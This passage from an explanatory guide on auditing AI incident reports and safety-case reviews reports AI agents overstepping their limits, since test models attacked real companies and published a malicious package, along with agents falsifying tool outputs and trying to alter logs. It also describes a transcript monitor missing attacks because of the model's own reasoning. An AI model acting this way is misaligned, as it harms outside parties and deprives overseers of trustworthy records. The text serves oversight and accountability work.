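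Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but because some transcripts had gaps, the set recorded a little over 90% of that activity. The test is good, but it can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels. The investigators knew of such channels and thought they carried a small share of the messages.

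The investigators worked quickly because AI agents did much of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Relying on these agents was also the investigation's main weakness. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model the investigators used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents are therefore better treated as estimates.

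The scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from July 7 onward. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of its own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Only OpenAI's own account supports the late-May and June warnings, although readers could easily assume that the investigators had confirmed it because the two reports appeared on the same day. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models did, which is a separate matter from what its staff knew.

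Even so, comparing the two reports can raise questions that are not answered in either. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If that share applies to the tasks, OpenAI's models have correctly answered at least 70 or so that they could not have solved in the intended way. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the models' past scores are too high because OpenAI's grader checked only the answer and not how the model got it.

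### Can the logs be trusted?

An auditor who compares a report with the logs assumes that the logs are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases they noticed were small tests and easy to spot, so this falsification probably didn't distort the main findings. However, the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the other finding. OpenAI could be right if its monitors read a separate record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. But the investigators believed that those transcripts were the real record, and guessed that a grader looking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript. An auditor would need to ask OpenAI which system wrote each log and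 whether an agent could alter what went into it.

The message board has a similar problem. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, although they had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

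Logs need authentication, a way to prove who or what wrote each entry and that nobody has changed it since. A developer can send each entry straight to storage that the agent cannot reach. The developer can also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the developer cannot rewrite the log without being detected either.

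None of this helps if an entry was false when the system recorded it. To detect that, an auditor needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control. Hugging Face's platform logs provided one for actions on its own servers, but most of what agents did inside OpenAI left no record on an outside system.

### Estimating unreported incidents

All these methods start from a reported incident. To estimate how many incidents went unreported, an auditor can use capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

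With incidents, two separate lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose a regulator has a list of 40 incidents, journalists have a list of 30, and 12 incidents are on both. The regulator's list contains 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

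The estimated total here is (40 × 30) / 12 = 100 incidents. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because spectacular failures attract both journalists and regulators. The lists therefore overlap too much, and the estimated total is too small.

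For example, suppose there are really 180 incidents, of which 30 are conspicuous and 150 are obscure:

| | All incidents | On the regulator's list | On the journalists' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Obscure | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, so the formula still gives 100, although the true number is 180. An auditor who could separate the two groups would get the right total by applying the formula to each, since (20 × 15) / 10 = 30 and (20 × 15) / 2 = 150, which add up to 180. But the estimate of 150 depends on only two shared incidents. One more would lower it to 100, and one fewer would raise it to 300.

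Errors can also push the estimate up. If the auditor fails to match three of the 12 shared incidents because the lists describe them differently, the formula gives (40 × 30) / 9, or about 133. Comparing lists also reveals little about incidents that the companies never detected. An auditor can treat a capture-recapture estimate as a reason to look for missing reports, but can't use it to tell which company failed to file one.

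### Incidents missing from company filings

An auditor can also start from known incidents and check whether companies disclosed them. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Chincholikar and Chawla did this with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media coverage. They matched 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

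| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A specific description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. To check their keyword searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that the searches had missed. A sample of 40 could still miss a few, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

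An incident's absence from a filing does not prove that the company broke a duty. Companies generally have to give investors information that is material to them, and an AI failure can badly harm one person without affecting the value of a company as large as Alphabet. No general US rule required listed companies to report AI incidents to the SEC during the study period. The researchers also didn't search press releases or company websites, where some firms may have disclosed more. The few incidents in the filings mostly had financial or legal consequences. For example, General Motors reported a cost of about $478 million for the Cruise incident.

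The sample is also lopsided, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the 307 incidents. The study excluded another 243 incidents because they involved private companies. Only seven incidents had any substantive disclosure, which is too few to tell whether companies are more likely to disclose severe incidents.

An auditor also cannot use these figures for a capture-recapture estimate, because Chincholikar and Chawla searched the filings only for incidents already in the database. For that estimate, someone would also have to search the filings for AI incidents that the database had missed.

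## Wrong explanations and the duty to correct them

An incident report can describe every event correctly and still be wrong about the cause, and the cause determines the remedy. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files because somebody gave it the wrong permissions, the developer can fix the permissions. If the agent would have deleted any file that got in its way, the developer has to change the model, and other customers are at risk until then. Within about six weeks in 2026, Anthropic changed its explanation for a series of attacks by its Claude models, and it published the experiments behind the change.

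### Testing a causal claim

To test an explanation, an auditor compares its predictions with those of a rival explanation and reruns the conditions to see which come true. Suppose the developer reports that the agent deleted the customer's files because the folder's label, "test", led it to mistake them for copies. A rival explanation is that the agent deletes anything that blocks its task, regardless of the label. The auditor restores the system to the moment before the deletion, changes the label to "live customer data" and runs the agent 100 times, because the same model can act differently each time. The deletions should almost stop if the developer is right, but continue at about the same rate if the rival explanation is right.

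The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. An agent that had mistaken the files for copies would write that they were copies, but an agent that was rationalising might write the same thing. Evidence scores zero on the confirmation measures described earlier if it is equally likely in both cases.

An incident can also have several causes. Lawyers often ask whether an event would have happened without a particular cause. Here, the misleading label and the agent's carelessness may both have been necessary, so this test can't rank them. A report that attributes the incident to the settings rather than the model therefore needs evidence about the model as well.

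### The July 30 post

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 runs. All three happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments.

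- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. The company reasoned that the prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

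The same post contained evidence against this. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, yet the attack continued. Anthropic considered this incident the most serious in its effects. So an auditor could have seen on July 30, without any new experiment, that the general explanation did not fit this incident.

### The correspondence with Congress

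On August 10, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic a letter with 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They noted that the company's classification seemed to rest on what the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what is driving a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the models' stated belief another way, such as by rerunning events under changed conditions, and if not, why the transcripts were strong enough evidence. They also asked what Anthropic still did not know.

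Anthropic replied on August 24. In a summary reproduced on the blog thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, quotes Anthropic as calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says Anthropic later walked this back. According to the blog, chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that the matter could have been handled better.

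The quoted sentence resembles a half-truth. Anthropic still maintains that the models pursued no goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the denial of "misaligned goals" may be accurate. But a model can do serious harm while pursuing an assigned goal, and a member of Congress could easily conclude from the sentence that the models had behaved properly. The words "rather than" also present the two causes as alternatives, though the attacks may have required both.

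On September 2, Casar (2026) replied that Anthropic's response was insufficient. He complained that the company had mentioned follow-up experiments but disclosed very little about their results. He also objected that, while Anthropic withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attacks. This objection is sound because a statement about what would have happened is also a causal claim, and outsiders cannot rerun the events without the records.

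Anthropic's own tests, published later in September, mostly supported the assurance. Anthropic found that the cyberattack filters on its public models would have stopped all three incidents, and that a separate safeguard in its coding tool would have stopped two. But it gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without those filters, so the assurance doesn't cover those partners.

Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic had relied on the same reasoning in July. An auditor can reduce this risk by judging the actions before reading the model's explanation.

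### What the reruns showed

Anthropic changed its explanation on August 31. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. It did not point out that Anthropic had classified the incidents differently in July.

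The full assessment followed in early September. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. To test the causes, its researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points, changed what the model saw or wrote, and measured what it did next.

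| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | The model mentioned that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
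| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Engagement with the target barely changed, from about 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engagement fell to about 23%, nearly all of it reading data |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictitious | The share of replays that stopped fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | Inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real | The share that stopped rose to 100% |

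If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, signs that the situation was real should have reduced them. For Mythos 5, those signs changed what the model wrote much more than what it did, which fits the rival explanation that it was set on finishing the task. That explanation is also incomplete, because an outright statement that the situation was real stopped the original plan. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real but assumed that it had permission to attack, so only evidence about permission made a difference.

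The July explanation fits the research model best, though the model's reasoning was also biased. The researchers showed a separate copy of the model each piece of evidence from when the original was deciding whether the internet was real. The copy judged 66% of the items to be signs of a real system, while the original had read only 31% that way. For Mythos 5 the gap was far wider, at 79% against 1%, but that comparison probably exaggerates the bias because the researchers asked the separate copies directly whether each item looked real, whereas the original model often didn't address the question.

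The replays also weakened a hopeful point in the July post. Anthropic had noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, but cautioned that establishing a pattern would require more testing. When the researchers replayed the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but its original decision may well have been lucky.

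Replays have their own limits. They begin with the model's earlier misconduct in its context, which may encourage more of it. Simulated responses cannot fully reproduce the original systems, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. The researchers also worked for Anthropic and were testing its earlier claim, although their findings contradicted it. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will initially last eight weeks.

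### The 150-run replication

Anthropic also built new exercises on a simulated internet. Each contained a misconfigured task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted how many of each model's 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
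| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

All the models faced the same kind of faulty task, yet their rates ranged from 12% to 82%. This is the best evidence that the misconfiguration was only part of the cause, because it shows that the choice of model made a large difference. The figures also give little support to the idea that newer models are always safer, since Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus 4.7.

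The replication provides less evidence about why the models acted as they did. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake, and this time it was correct. Its reasoning would look the same whether the model believed this or was using it as an excuse. The percentages also aren't rates for ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

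### From cause to remedy

In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Later experiments cast some doubt on this. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule in the opening prompt might work better than a reminder halfway through an attack, but a model that drifts from an instruction within three turns may not follow one for nearly 2,000 actions.

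Anthropic also looked for causes in how it had trained Mythos 5. It had made two versions and trained only one on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as giving up when a task is impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

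Anthropic tested this by resuming training from a midway point with more of those tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The company still found no single root cause, but these results point to a training decision it can change. No one would have found that decision from an account limited to the misconfiguration.

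### Honest revision or premature conclusion?

The July post was arguably an honest first account. Anthropic published it six days after identifying the incidents, presented it as its current understanding and promised to update it. The post included evidence against its own conclusion, such as the Opus 4.7 runs that continued after the model recognised a real system. The company then paid for a large investigation and published results that embarrassed it, including its choice of the less cautious version of Mythos 5.

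Anthropic can be faulted for classifying the cause before it had tested the models' stated beliefs. It later said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. That wish justifies a short analysis but not a firm conclusion, because a company can report what happened and leave the cause open. The classification also served Anthropic's interests, since it appeared in a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

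The August 24 reply is harder to defend than the July post. By then another three weeks had passed, members of Congress had asked about this exact weakness, and experiments were under way. A week after the reply, Anthropic publicly named two alignment problems. To judge whether the reply was out of date when Anthropic sent it, an auditor would need the dates of the first replay results, the drafts of the reply, and the names of the people who saw each.

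### When a correction is due, and how to mark it

A developer's duty to correct should begin when it has evidence that would change the conclusions of its account. Waiting for a complete new explanation takes too long, because people keep relying on the old one. The first correction can be a single sentence withdrawing the claim while the investigation continues.

The fourth incident shows why the date of discovery matters. The AI agents Anthropic used for its original search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR. In those transcripts they found an attack from January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6, which had tried to abandon an impossible task but couldn't because of a fault in the harness. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

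The discovery disproved the July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April. The August 31 post still referred only to the three incidents from July, and on September 2 Casar asked whether those were the only ones. If Anthropic had already found the fourth incident by August 31, that post was the obvious place to disclose it, even if only in a sentence.

A correction should give the date, the old statement, the new one and the reason for the change. Anthropic included most of these in a note dated September 10 at the end of its assessment. It corrected the time the repository took to remove the malicious package from about 90 minutes to under an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model gained access to from several to one. Both errors had made the incidents look worse than they were.

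The July post's update is much less useful. Its one dated note, from August 3, corrects the name of the evaluation involved in the OpenAI incident. The post still gives the old classification of the cause without a warning, so someone who reads only that post will get an explanation that Anthropic has abandoned.

### Who should hear, and which decisions to reopen

The correction should go to everyone who received the original account. Here that includes the members of Congress addressed in a written reply and the organisations whose systems the models entered. A new blog post may not reach them. Others may also have copied the original explanation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry dated September 1, attributes the attacks to misconfigured test environments, though Anthropic had named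 the two alignment problems a day earlier. A developer can notify the main databases, even though it can't control every copy.

Notification also matters when a model has put false information into somebody else's records. In The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Philadelphia police describe a false tip about an unsolved homicide that a Claude model submitted on July 18. Anthropic told them in October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered these incidents only in late September, so most of the delay came from poor detection. A notification deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay. On the day Anthropic published its report of the tip, the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify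 affected parties.

The developer should also list the decisions that relied on the old account and check each one. Anthropic's decision to resume outside cybersecurity tests is probably still sound, because the new rules on isolation and live monitoring are useful whether the models are mistaken or reckless. Anthropic should re-examine access to Mythos 5 without cyber filters, because the company now knows that the model is unusually willing to cause harm in this kind of exercise. Anthropic has also admitted that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. An auditor should therefore apply the correction test to the assessment that supported the model's release, as well as to the incident report.

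OpenAI's disclosure rules of September 2026 explicitly link incidents to earlier safety claims. As quoted in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, the company aims to disclose behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", as well as failures that call an alignment method or safeguard into question. Under such a rule, the Mythos 5 attack would count as evidence against earlier statements about the model's safety, even if the immediate fault lay in someone else's test environment.

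The quoted rules, however, cover only new behaviour and new failures. Between July and September, much of what changed was Anthropic's explanation of behaviour it had already reported. A developer could close this gap by also promising to disclose any finding that changes the stated cause of a published incident. Someone would still have to check that it kept that promise, because the company itself decides whether a finding meets its criteria.

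## Redactions and limits on what a reviewer may see

A developer usually decides which parts of a safety case the public can read, which records an outside reviewer can see, and which questions the reviewer may examine. Each decision limits, in a different way, what a reader can safely conclude.

### Three limits on an audit

A redaction is information removed from the public version of a document. For example, the developer of model M might black out the laboratory steps in its biology trial. Readers can't judge that passage, but a reviewer who has seen it can tell them whether it matters.

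An access limit hides evidence from the reviewer as well as from readers. If M's developer never mentions its second trial, the reviewer may approve the safety case in good faith, and readers will see no redaction mark to show that something is missing.

A scope limit puts a question outside the review. A statistician who checks only the figures from M's trial may see all the data and find no errors, but her approval is not evidence that M's filters work. The Hugging Face investigators accepted such a limit when they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. Scope limits are easy to overlook when several reviewers divide a document. METR has reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment and on automated research. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator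 METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Each review covers one kind of risk, so together they don't amount to an endorsement of the whole report.

A rough calculation shows how much an access limit can cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that M's records contain a fact that would overturn the safety case, and that a reviewer would recognise it on sight. The reviewer reads 80% of the records and finds nothing. If the fact was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it exists falls to:

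(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 4.8%

But the developer chose which fifth to withhold. If there was a 50% chance that such a fact would be in that fifth, the result is:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80) ≈ 11.1%

Redactions can weaken a review even when no one is dishonest, because the most sensitive records are often the most relevant. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes over redactions.

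### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public, because a full account of how M's filters fail would help people get around them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding some safety information, and also cites the commercial sensitivity of details about computing power and training. Secrecy also protects customers, who can be identified from transcripts of real conversations. Even METR staff with employee-level access are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

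California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under the law when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The list doesn't mention personal data, but the last ground would cover redactions required by privacy law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions later.

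A redacted passage can be a genuine trade secret and also the weakest part of the safety case, but the rule doesn't require the developer to tell readers whether seeing it would change their view of the risk.

### METR's redaction statement

METR tries to fill that gap with a "redaction summary statement". In the statement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

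Readers can't apply the correction test to a passage they can't see. METR has read the hidden text, so it tests materiality for them by judging whether its conclusions depend on the passage, and it publishes the answer. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to take the developer's word that the passage is unimportant. METR's statement covers only its own conclusions, so a passage it found unimportant might still matter to a reader with a stricter limit on risk.

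The statement can't cover evidence that METR never saw. It can also miss facts that the developer told METR privately and never put in the report, since there was no text to redact. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave out each such fact.

### October 2025: asking about what is missing

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first in this series, covers a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. To find out what it had not been shown, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist". Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's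 dangerous abilities. A checklist makes withholding information riskier for a developer, because one that confirms this assumption while holding back an essential fact has made a false statement.

One of Anthropic's answers to METR, about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, turned out to be unreliable. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No redaction statement could have revealed the error, because Anthropic apparently hadn't known about it.

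METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had done only one interview when it published, so its finding of no substantial inconsistencies is weak evidence.

METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. Its formal test was whether a redaction was material to its *disagreements* with Anthropic. That test could have missed redacted passages that METR needed in order to agree, but METR disclosed that there were some. They concerned how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. Readers have to take METR's conclusion that the findings applied to Opus 4.1 on trust, because it relied on redacted information. METR also could not directly verify the computing estimates.

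### February and March 2026: answers outside the report

Anthropic showed METR the five passages it had redacted from its public sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little downside.

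The private answers affected the review more than the redactions did. They led METR to drop three objections and reduce the severity of at least one other. For example, METR had wanted to know whether the model wrote openly in its reasoning about cheating on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that it generally did. METR had also worried about Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people had done a basic check of those.

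The report described Opus 4.6 as better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. One false statement in M's safety case can cause the same loss of trust.

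Some findings required no special access. The report stated that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic's public system card showed that three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up that METR thought might have pressured them.

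Anthropic then revised the report. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the March version, drops two significant and six minor issues but still concludes that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) advises readers in its summary of the two reviews to consult the earlier one, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. METR also acknowledges that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about the model rather than the quality of the February report.

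### May 2026: a weak case for a conclusion METR accepted

The next review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, the danger that a model could take over researchers' work and speed up progress in risky fields. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

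METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reader who knew only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would not know that METR had found the report's support inadequate.

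### October 2026: when hidden examples weaken the case

On October 20, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed whether Anthropic had shown that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

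After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions were therefore material to anyone judging the monitoring, even though the withheld examples didn't overturn the conclusion that the risk was low. They also made the public version misleading by omission on this point, whatever Anthropic's reason for making them.

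Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions to their review, but this does not mean that the public risk report was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers based this fairly brief review only on the internal version of the report. They could therefore detect differences between it and the public version, but an error that appeared in both would have been much harder to find.

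### November 2026: when most of the evidence is hidden

METR had far more access for two documents it published on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The private version of Anthropic's report was less certain than the public one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that exceeding two "seems plausible". The public sentence was a fair summary of the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would probably take "not yet" to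 mean that Anthropic had ruled out a twofold speedup. As in *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion can mislead if its author doesn't disclose how doubtful its basis is.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Unlike the reassuring redaction statements above, its statement reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

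Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's main capability index have been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but readers are much less able to check that figure than the first, because Anthropic withheld details of what was driving the speedup.

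Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

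The safety half of this argument is plausible, but it supports what Anthropic would want for commercial reasons anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden evidence would help a competitor. Secrecy is also unusually harmful here. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Two competent reviewers will report the same thing if a log shows that M failed a test, but they may disagree about ambiguous evidence, and the public gets only the opinion of the reviewer whom the company admitted.

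Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had made the general case for publication in September. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI.
2. An evaluator's verdict on that risk therefore depends on difficult scientific judgements.
3. Outsiders can check those judgements only if they can see the evidence behind them.
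4. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of that evidence as they can.

Under this standard, the public would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement. Cotra adds that publication would let companies learn from one another's safety work and help outsiders tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

McCandlish's objection applies more strongly to publishing training methods than to publishing monitoring failures, which would do little to help a rival train a better model. Where publication is too dangerous, Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same evidence and ask for an independent interpretation. The public wouldn't see the evidence, but it would learn whether the two evaluators agreed.

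### Levels of access

A verdict is more informative if readers know how much the reviewer could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The October review, which rested on one internal document, would rank low on this scale.

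Anthropic is developing three tiers of its own, which Reuters describes:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Control over publication | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that evaluators may publicly challenge | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

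The tiers measure access, and the assurance levels measure how much a reader can conclude. Wide access doesn't guarantee strong assurance, because six METR employees can't read everything they are allowed to open. Someone who has to ask for each document can ask only for those they have reason to think exist.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

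This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact. It could also exclude the evidence an auditor most needs from interviews, such as an engineer's memory of a warning that nobody wrote down. Thezvi's main complaint is that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Can a reviewer who depends on the developer be independent?

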